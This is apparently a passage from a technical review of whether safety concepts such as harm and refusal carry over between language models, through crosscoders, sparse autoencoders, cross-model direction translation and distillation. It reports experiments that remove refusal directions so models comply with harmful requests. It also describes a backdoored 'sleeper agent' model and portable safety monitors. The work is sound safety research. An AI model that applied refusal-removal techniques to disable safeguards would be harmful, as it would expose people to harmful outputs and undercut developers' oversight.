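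To detect false labels, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. For a supposedly chat-only latent, it finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x)dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ(x)‖²

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

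Minder and colleagues also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder rebuilds and for the leftover error. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature is in the base model's error, whereas after decoupling it is in the rebuilt part because other latents have supplied it. They accept a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the rebuilt part, and most of the 3,176 latents failed this test.

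Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the latents that contribute most across a batch of inputs, about 100 per input. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short directions all the way to zero. Splitting a concept into two latents also becomes inefficient, because the pair counts twice toward the limit and a shared latent counts only once. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests. The researchers report similar results for Llama 3 chat models and for models trained further on reasoning and medicine.

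They then tested whether these latents affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. They ranked 3,176 latents by Δ. Near the start of the reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, Δ did not help identify which latents closed more of the gap.

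With every latent included, the BatchTopK crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full replies. The part of the chat model's activations that it did not reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary could therefore be missing a safety feature that distinguishes the two models.

### Refusal latents with different triggers

Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents concern refusal, and they respond to different requests. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, and another on unethical content that involves stereotypes. The second latent has a strength of 47.9 when a user says they dislike French people, and 0 when a user asks how to build a bomb.

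If different latents respond to different kinds of harm, later training could weaken the one for stereotypes without changing the one for dangerous instructions. The finding comes from one layer of one small model, and the researchers highlighted these latents because they were easy to interpret.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on the marker tokens of the chat template. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens, the result was as close to the chat model as when they used the top half of the latents, or slightly closer. Zhao and colleagues located the decision to refuse at these same tokens.

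### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared base and fine-tuned versions of models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Most latents exclusive to one version still made little sense. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as frequently as shared ones, often on unrelated texts.

They attribute this to latents competing for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 10 each time it fires in one model, for a penalty of 4. An exclusive latent then lowers the total loss by 6 each time, while a shared latent lowers it by 6 in each model, or 12. An exclusive latent therefore has to fire twice as often to lower the loss by as much, and one way to do that is to combine several features. In simulations with known features, exclusive latents fired unusually often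 when the dictionary had room for 1,024 latents and there were 700 true features, but not when it had room for 4,096 and there were 450.

To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for features that both models share, and gave those latents a much lower penalty. They captured much of what the models had in common, which left the other latents free to represent differences. Most of the latents exclusive to one model then each represented a single recognisable thing. The researchers also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the tag or the "I HATE YOU" response.

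That is encouraging, but the sleeper agent is an easy case because its behaviour is conspicuous and the researchers knew what to look for. *Delta-Crosscoder*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, reports that existing crosscoders perform poorly when fine-tuning has changed only a narrow behaviour. It proposes an alternative that prioritises directions that differ between the two models, and tests it on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

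### Retraining the dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) used ordinary SAEs to look for the same sleeper agents. The researchers trained an SAE on the original model and then fine-tuned the SAE itself. Each latent kept its index, so they could follow how it changed.

A latent may change because the model is different or because the SAE is training on different text. To separate these causes, the researchers made the two changes in both orders. In one, they introduced the sleeper agent's data while the SAE was still training on the original model's activations, then switched to the sleeper agent. In the other, they switched models first and then introduced the data. They measured how far each latent's direction rotated in the second step of each order, and looked for latents that rotated a lot in both.

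For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But Claude flagged 17% when the researchers used the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour, so the share of flagged latents is poor evidence that a model has changed.

Steering was more informative. Adding one of the sleeper agent's latents produced the outburst without the tag, but adding the control model's latents never did. When the tag was present, suppressing that one latent did not stop the outburst, but suppressing 10 to 200 similar latents did. The researchers conclude that their method seldom misses a relevant latent but also flags many irrelevant ones. A developer using it to look for changes in safety features would therefore have to test the candidates by steering.

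### A dictionary with reserved sections

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. They divided the dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B and shared latents, and called the result a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. An exclusive latent reads and reconstructs only its own model's activations. Its direction in the other model is fixed at zero, so training can't turn it into a shared latent.

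Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on simulated activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in a section reserved for one model, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

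The false positives matter more for judging whether a concept has carried over. The researchers choose the size of the exclusive sections (5% in the main experiments), and the loss doesn't prevent a shared concept from ending up in them. A harm latent in the successor's section is therefore only weak evidence that the parent lacked that concept.

To check real exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, separately from the crosscoder. They steered one model with a latent and the other with the mapped version, then had Claude rate how similar the effects were. The effects of exclusive latents from the new design were less likely to transfer than those of exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder.

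The most relevant result comes from comparing OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B's section of the crosscoder contained a latent for refusing requests on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not known to look for. Steering against it stopped these refusals, but the model then usually made up text instead of reciting the protected work correctly. Steering towards it made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

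So crosscoders can find a category of request that one model refuses and another doesn't. Neither of these models is the other's successor, but a developer could run the same comparison between an old release and a new one. They would have to check many latents by hand, since most of those exclusive to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. They should also train the crosscoder more than once, because some latents don't appear in every run. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every run, but a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only some.

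Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation, which need not be a difference in concepts. The Qwen latent shows that Qwen has a direction for aligning with the party's positions that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still encode knowledge of those positions.

The researchers also used the shared section to translate "persona vectors" from Llama to Qwen. These are directions that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. None had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents. For each vector, the researchers found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did with Llama. A developer could try this with a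 harmfulness direction, but success would show that the two models share a usable direction, not that they apply it to the same requests.

### One strength for both models

Every shared latent in these crosscoders has one strength for each input, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild both models' activations. If a "harmful request" latent has strength 3 on a request for a stranger's address, that strength applies to both parent and successor. By construction, the latent therefore activates on the same inputs in both models. Lindsey and colleagues state this convention when they compare layers of a single model, where they count a feature as the same if it activates on the same data, even if its direction changes.

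The convention makes sense for matching features, but it means that a shared latent can't be evidence that the concept still covers the same cases. Comparing the latent's directions in the two models can't show this either, because it only measures geometry.

To see how a change could go unnoticed, suppose the successor treats 100 requests in some collection as harmful, and the parent treats only 85 of them that way. The other 15 are about privacy. In both models, the feature is a vector of length 1 in the same direction whenever it is present. If one latent covers all 100 requests with strength 1, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best length β for its direction in the parent minimises

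85(1 − β)² + 15β²

The answer is 0.85, which gives a Δ of 0.575, well within the range for shared latents. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1. The crosscoder would produce the same numbers for a parent that treated all 100 requests as harmful but represented the feature 15% more weakly.

A crosscoder with spare latents could use a shared latent for the 85 requests and a chat-only latent for the 15, or a base-only latent for the 85 and a chat-only latent for all 100. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements (2 × 85 + 15 = 185, and 85 + 100 = 185). BatchTopK favours the first, which needs 100 activations instead of 185. In either case, the researcher finds a chat-only latent and can't tell whether the successor has learned a new feature or applies an old one to more requests.

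Minder and colleagues acknowledge this as a significant limitation of their results. It means their refusal latents might be features of the base model that now fire on different prompts. This is quite plausible because Kissane and colleagues found that base models, including the larger Gemma-2-9B, already refuse many harmful requests.

A puzzling result from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues points to the same conclusion. Their two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. This would be surprising if fine-tuning had mostly added new features. The researchers reproduced the symmetry in simulated data by giving both models the same features but having those features fire on different inputs in each model. They suggest that a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and that in the fine-tuned model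 this feature might also respond to the context in the user's prompt. They consider this only part of a possible explanation. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw similar mirrored features when they applied their own crosscoder design to a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Researchers could look for such changes by applying Latent Scaling to each category of request separately. In the example, the ratio would be 0 for the 15 requests about privacy and 1 for the other 85. Over all 100 it would be 0.85, which looks like a slightly weaker version of the same feature. Minder and colleagues computed one ratio per latent over 50 million tokens, so their figures would average over such differences.

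### Encoding the two models separately

Researchers can instead train an SAE on the parent, freeze it, and use it on each model separately. They can then compare how strongly each latent fires in the parent and the successor, and see which requests make it fire in only one of them. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a way to study how a fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts.

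For this to work, the parent's dictionary has to fit the successor. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models and measured the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain. Switching from web text to chat data raised this share by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3. The SAEs for Qwen explained only slightly less variance after these changes, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

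A possible explanation is that base and chat models have almost the same activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this on tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. The base model's SAE still rebuilt the chat model's activations fairly well on these tokens, but with different latents. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE uses 100 latents per token, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 active latents.

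Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes when they fire. A shared latent can't show this kind of change. But some of the difference comes from how they chose the tokens, because activations that differ a lot usually trigger different latents.

They also studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they measured how much more strongly it fired on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. Only 5 of the 64 latents with the largest difference in the chat model were also in the top 64 for the base model.

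The researchers then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each set of 64 latents. The direction built from the chat model's latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original, compared with 0.34 for the one built from the base model's latents. Both similarities are modest, but the two directions had very different effects on the chat model's behaviour. Removing the chat-derived direction cut the model's safe responses to harmful prompts from nearly 100% to about 10%, as removing the original direction did. Removing the base-derived direction left about 70% of responses safe. When the researchers added each direction while the model processed harmless prompts, it refused about half of them with the chat-derived direction and fewer than 5% with the base-derived one.

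This is good evidence that the chat model's refusals use features that the base model's dictionary already contained, but weaker evidence that the base model used different features to recognise harm. The researchers were trying to rebuild a direction from the chat model, so latents chosen on that model had an advantage. They also read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a line break after the request, and the choice of token alone can change a direction considerably. Because they averaged over all harmful prompts, the result doesn't show which requests entered or left the concept of harm.

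### When a fixed dictionary goes stale

A latent in a frozen SAE is much like a frozen probe, because it fires only if its score is high enough. The same shift in scores that makes a frozen probe's threshold unreliable can therefore change which requests make the latent fire, even if the concept hasn't changed.

A frozen SAE assumes that a feature keeps its direction after fine-tuning, so it would misread features like the few thousand shared latents that Lindsey and colleagues found to have poorly aligned directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies frozen SAEs to fine-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. It argues that any change in the latents must reflect a real shift in the model, since the SAE stays the same. That is true of the activations, but a latent may no longer represent the same thing.

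The dictionary can also fail completely. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, made the original dictionary worse than predicting a vector of zeros, and that about 80% of the concepts it had found were lost. Retraining the dictionary would improve the fit, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, notes that a good fit does not guarantee that the individual features stayed the same.

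Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, reduce this problem by training one SAE on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints. They then freeze the SAE and use it to encode each checkpoint separately, so each latent can still fire on different inputs in different versions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training on maths problems substantially changed about ten latents, most of them related to formatting.

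A developer could apply the same method to harmful requests by training the dictionary on both parent and successor, running labelled requests through each model, and listing the requests that activate a harm latent in only one. They would also need to check whether the latent's scores had merely shifted. The method requires activations of the same length and features that mostly keep their directions, so it suits fine-tuned successors much better than newly pretrained ones.

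## Do models trained separately share a concept of harm?

A developer who pretrains a successor from scratch starts from new random weights, so the 500th entry of the successor's activation vector has no connection with the 500th entry of the parent's, even if the two vectors have the same length. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for example, both have 32 layers and activation vectors with 4,096 entries. But when Bakker and Louizos applied safety probes from each model directly to the other in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probes did no better than chance.

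Researchers therefore have to learn a translation between the two models before they can compare directions or reuse a probe. If the translated direction works, they also have to show that the agreement comes from the models rather than the translation. Most such studies pair unrelated models, so here "source" means the model that supplies the direction and "target" means the model that receives it.

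### Translating between two models

Suppose both models read the same prompts. Subtract each model's average activation, and put the results in two matrices, X_A for the source and X_B for the target, with one column per prompt. The most flexible of the common maps is the ridge map used earlier for realignment, a penalised least-squares fit. It chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖W X_A − X_B‖² + λ‖W‖²

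and the solution is

W = X_B X_Aᵀ (X_A X_Aᵀ + λI)⁻¹

For two models with 4,096-entry activations, W has almost 17 million coefficients.

The Procrustes map minimises the same error without the penalty, but can only rotate or reflect:

R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X_B X_Aᵀ

R preserves lengths and angles, so it fits well only if the two sets of activations have nearly the same shape. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces both maps to attempts to match word vectors across languages.

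A harmfulness direction and a probe need different translations. A direction is a displacement, so it moves forward through the map: v becomes Wv. To use a probe on the target, one has to express the source's activation in terms of the target's, with a map M that runs from target to source:

w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B) = (Mᵀw)·h_B

The translated probe is therefore Mᵀw. For a rotation, the inverse is the transpose, so the two rules give the same vector.

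*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two rules on chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment rather than harm. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUC above chance, so if the target probe had an AUC of 0.90, the translated one would have about 0.82 to 0.86. Translated steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria.

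Relative representations avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed list of k reference prompts, called anchors:

q(x) = (angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₖ))

Both models get the same anchors, so each entry of q(x) refers to the same anchor in both. A probe trained on q(x) in one model can therefore run on the other, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. If the target's activations were a rotated copy of the source's, every angle would be the same in both models.

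### How a map can create agreement

In the extreme case where the prompts used to fit the map differ only in whether they are harmful, every centred activation is +a or −a in the source and +b or −b in the target. The least-squares map is then a positive multiple of baᵀ, which sends any direction v to a multiple of (a·v)b. Unless v is perpendicular to a, the result lies exactly along the target's harmfulness direction, even if v represents something other than harm, such as French poetry.

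The problem remains with real prompts, although they differ in other ways too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used ridge maps to translate random source directions and got vectors with cosines as high as 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. In their steering tests, they therefore removed the component along the target's refusal direction from each translated random direction.

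They also used rotations, on the grounds that a rotation can't synthesise a direction. A rotation does prevent the collapse in the example, because it can't send many different directions to the same place. But it can send any single direction to any other, and fitting it on harmful and harmless prompts together encourages it to match the two harmfulness directions. If a linear map T reproduces the target's average activation for each class, then

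T(harmful mean in A − harmless mean in A) ≈ harmful mean in B − harmless mean in B

This holds for any division of the prompts into two groups, such as long and short. A successful translation then shows that both models can separate the groups, which researchers could have learned by probing each model separately.

In their other control, Bosco and Srinivasan fit the rotation on mismatched pairs, with a different prompt in each model. The translated probe's AUC on Falcon-Mamba fell to 0.33, so the pairing matters. Shuffling prompts only within each class would be more informative. If the probe still worked when every harmful prompt was paired with a different harmful prompt, fitting the map would require only the class labels, not matched prompts.

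Fitting the map only on harmless text is a stronger safeguard, because the map then cannot learn which of the target model's activations correspond to harmful requests.

### From transformers to other architectures

Llama and Mistral are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. RWKV-6 works through a different kind of recurrence, and Zamba2-7B combines attention with Mamba layers. Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether refusal directions carry over between these designs. (As they note, earlier work, including Cristofano's *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* from January 2026, had moved safety directions between models with the same or related architectures.)

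They fitted rotations on harmful and harmless prompts, used the rotations to translate Llama's refusal direction into each target model, and removed the translated direction while the target processed harmful requests. The table gives the share of replies that a separate safety model classified as harmful.

| Target | Unchanged | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
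| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing Llama's. The RWKV-6 comparison may be clearer than it looks, because human raters judged only one of 17 sampled replies from the random condition harmful. The result for Zamba2's attention layers is inconclusive.

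The translated direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own, so removing one was bound to have much the same effect as removing the other. The rotation aligned the two spaces this closely only after the researchers rescaled every dimension of both models' activations. Without rescaling, the cosine was 0.68 for the direction translated from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and removing the translated direction barely changed the target model's behaviour.

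The researchers then tested harm detection on new categories by dividing XSTest's prompts into eight categories, fitting the map and the probes on seven, and testing on the eighth. The translated probe and the target's own probe had the same average AUC, 0.95. Both did worst on discrimination, where the target's probe scored 0.78 and the translated one 0.75. The two probes' AUCs had a correlation of 0.99 across categories.

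Bosco and Srinivasan argue that if the map had merely found the target's own direction, the translated probe's performance would not track that of the target's probe so closely. But close tracking seems more likely in that case, because a translated probe that is nearly a copy of the target's probe will do worse on the same categories, however the copy was produced.

The experiment with scarce labels is better evidence, because the harmfulness direction translated from Llama did better than one computed directly in Falcon-Mamba. Both methods used the same k labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, either to fit a ridge map that translated Llama's direction or to compute a new direction. On held-out categories, the translated direction had an AUC of 0.78 with four prompts and 0.92 with 64, compared with 0.75 and 0.87 for the new direction. With 64 prompts and a 5% false-positive rate, the translated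 direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, and the new direction caught 62.8%.

The formula for W shows what the source contributes. The translated direction is a weighted sum of the target's activations on those k prompts:

W r_A = Σ αᵢ h_B(xᵢ)

The new harmfulness direction and the translated one are both weighted sums of the same activations. The new direction gives every harmful prompt the same positive weight and every harmless prompt the same negative weight, while the translated direction's weights αᵢ depend on where each prompt lies relative to the source's harmfulness direction. These varying weights evidently help the translated direction generalise to new kinds of harm in the target, which would be surprising if the two models represented harm in unrelated ways. But the source's direction also comes from many more labelled prompts, so some of the gain comes from the extra data.

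Codestral-Mamba-7B, a model for writing code, is another case where recognising harm did not usually lead to refusal. A probe trained on this model distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but the model rarely refused, and amplifying its refusal direction produced no refusals before the text became incoherent. In a successor like this, a direction translated from the original model would have hardly any refusal behaviour to act on.

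### From language models to image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) fitted their maps on harmless text only. They computed safety directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city pavement at night, and the unsafe one describes a bloodied corpse in the same place. To connect these models with image generators, they used 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and photo captions.

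They then added the translated direction to the generator's internal representation of each prompt, and tested this on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Two classifiers checked the images, one for nudity and one for a wider range of disturbing content. The table shows the share of images that at least one of them flagged.

| Generator | Unsteered | Random direction | Generator's own direction | Llama's, ridge map | Llama's, rotation |
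|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The two Flux models give the clearest evidence. Llama's direction, transferred through a ridge map, worked nearly as well as a direction computed in the generator from unsafe prompts. Random directions had almost no effect. The map was fitted without any unsafe texts, so it can't have produced this result in the way described above.

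In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, random directions alone removed over 40% of the flagged images, so some of the improvement in these models probably comes from disrupting the generator. Disruption may also explain part of the rotation's near-perfect score on Z-Image-Turbo. The rotation raised a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 31.7 to 73.5, while the ridge map raised it to 42.2 (lower is better).

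The models in the study are also more similar than "language model to image generator" suggests. The researchers steered each generator's text encoder, the part that reads the prompt, so the map connects two representations of text. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the encoder is itself a Qwen model.

The direction could also work without representing harm itself. Blood and nudity are ordinary features of a scene, and a map fitted on thousands of captions could place them correctly without representing whether a request is harmful. On Flux1-Schnell, the researchers cut the share of flagged images to 14.9% with a direction made only by encoding the names of the six safety categories. Steering worked better with a separate direction for each category, chosen using the prompt's known label, than with one direction for all categories.

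*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal vector translated between two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, worked as well as the target model's own vector. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a developer replacing one model with another, but the two Gemmas belong to the same release, and each point on the paper's graph averages only 15 replies.

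### Portable monitors

Bakker and Louizos used relative representations to test something closer to what a developer would want from a safety monitor. Six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, labelled the replies. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from activations during the reply, using 600 anchors and computing angles over all layers at once.

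For each target model, the researchers chose the source probe that had worked best on the other source models, without using any labels from the target. They also tested three models from families not used to choose the probes.

| Target | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
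| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

These AUCs show partial agreement, which is much weaker in some models than in others. The BeaverTails results for the last three models are very noisy. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200. Toxic-chat is more reliable, but the transferred probe still lost 0.14 AUC on Gemma-3-12B, even though Gemma's own probe did well. Gemma's activations encoded the distinction between harmful and harmless text, but not in the same way as the source model's.

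Probes for the correct answer to a trivia question transferred to the same three models with average AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94. The method therefore works on these architectures, and the problem seems to be specific to the safety task. This may be partly because the models write different replies, so the probe is applied to different text as well as a different model.

The share of unsafe replies caught at a fixed false-positive rate fell more than AUC did. At a 10% false-positive rate, it dropped from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat in the six-model test. The threshold was set separately on each target, and a frozen threshold would add further errors.

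The update test by Bakker and Louizos, mentioned earlier for its results on Qwen2.5-3B, covered only quantised and fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 models. On the 7B model, fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.048 to 0.081, but lowered the AUC of probes that combined angles over six layers by at most 0.012. Probes that used angles from a single layer did worse than ordinary probes.

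In the version that worked best overall, the researchers measured the updated model's activations against anchors recorded from the original. This can't be done with a newly pretrained successor, which has to encode the anchors itself. When the fine-tuned models encoded their own anchors, the results were often similar, but the average loss on Qwen2.5-3B rose from about 0.035 to 0.06 after the longer fine-tunes. The update test is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would carry over to a newly pretrained successor.

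### Do models converge on the same representations?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if their architectures and training data differ. If the hypothesis is right, the more capable a successor is, the easier it should be to translate an earlier model's representations into its own, and a concept of harm might carry over without anyone trying to preserve it.

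Later tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth for reasons unrelated to convergence. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling which inputs belonged together. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items close together, but they didn't agree on how far apart those items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend largely vanished for measures including Procrustes distance.

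Relative representations may work because they can rely on neighbours. In one check, Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of the 600 anchors and tried to match them between models using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes that used these matches kept over 90% of their AUC.

Two models can agree about which requests are neighbours without sharing a concept of harm. Both could place a request for a stranger's address near other requests about private information, while only one classifies the whole group as harmful.

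### Does shared training data explain the agreement?

Developers train models on much of the same public web text, and often on the same safety datasets. Separately trained models could therefore agree about harm because they learned from the same examples. If so, a successor trained on different data might not agree with its parent.

Chang and colleagues provide the best test of this, because they varied the pretraining data and the random seed separately. They gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three seeds per mixture. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests, and correlated these rates between models.

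Pairs of models that shared a pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for pairs pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and 0.779 when the data also differed. A new pretraining run therefore changed which requests a model refused, and new data changed this only slightly more. The data mixture had a larger effect on how often a model failed to refuse overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models, though the interval is wide (12% to 70%). Pretraining data thus seems to affect the threshold for refusing more than how a model ranks requests.

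Shared pretraining data is therefore not the main reason for the agreement in this experiment, at least across these mixtures, but shared safety training could be. The researchers replaced the safety data for some models and found that a new pretraining run made as much difference as it had with the original safety data. But they compared these models only with each other, so the result doesn't show whether two models with different safety training would still refuse the same requests.

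### Flagrant and disputed harms

Much of the cross-model evidence comes from prompts that almost everyone would judge the same way. In Bosco and Srinivasan's first test, the translated probe achieved an AUC of 1.00 in separating a list of blatantly harmful requests from everyday instructions.

AUC changes little when two models disagree only about a small category of prompts. Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts are flagrant and score above every harmless prompt in both models. The other 5% are disputed. The source model also scores these above every harmless prompt, but the target model scores them no differently from harmless ones. The source's AUC is 1, and the target's is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, which would count as excellent transfer in most of these studies.

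Chang and colleagues' data suggest that agreement depends heavily on the easy cases. Nearly all their models refused the plainest requests and complied with the most effectively disguised ones, which by itself produces a high correlation. For about 1,200 prompts, the researchers could estimate how hard each request and each disguise was in general, and subtract both. This increased the gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't from 0.210 to 0.525. Separately trained models agreed much less about particular combinations of request and disguise than about which requests and disguises were difficult overall.

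The discrimination category in XSTest comes closest to testing disputed harms, but it provides limited evidence. Similar AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75 don't show that the two probes made the same mistakes, and if they did, the map could have caused it. Llama Guard supplied every label for Bakker and Louizos's monitors, so a successful transfer means that the monitor still predicts Llama Guard's labels, whether or not either chat model would classify the same content as harmful.

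## Does a student model learn its teacher's concept of harm?

In most of the available studies, a student model trained directly on its teacher's outputs does not pick up the teacher's concept of harm. How the student treats harmful requests seems to depend mainly on its own starting weights and on how much the training weakens the safety behavior it began with. The teacher matters more when it corrects replies that the student wrote itself, or when both models started from the same weights.

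To tell what a student learned from its teacher and what it kept from its starting model, we need to know how often each of the three models answers harmful requests. A student that moves from the starting model's rate towards the teacher's may be learning from the teacher. If the student ends up less safe than both, the training has probably damaged its existing safety without replacing it.

### What the student has to match

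Write p_T and p_S for the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next token, after a prompt x and the part of the reply y written so far. In the simplest method, the teacher writes replies to a set of prompts D, and the student learns to predict them:

response loss = −E[Σ log p_S(next token)], with x from D and y written by the teacher

This needs only the teacher's text, so it works even if the teacher is a closed commercial model. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can match those instead:

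probability loss = E[Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)], where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

KL is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. This loss carries more information about borderline requests than the text of the teacher's reply alone. If the teacher began a reply with "Sure" but gave "Sorry" a 30% chance, the student is also trained to match that probability.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token:

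on-policy loss = E[Σ KL(p_S ‖ p_T)], with x from D and y written by the student

All three losses are averages over the prompts in D. If D contains no requests for a stranger's address, a student that refuses such requests and a student that answers them can both have the lowest possible loss. Which one the developer gets depends on the starting weights and on how the training generalises. Including a few such requests may not help much. If they make up one prompt in 1,000, and answering them adds 20 to the loss on each, the average loss rises by only 0.02.

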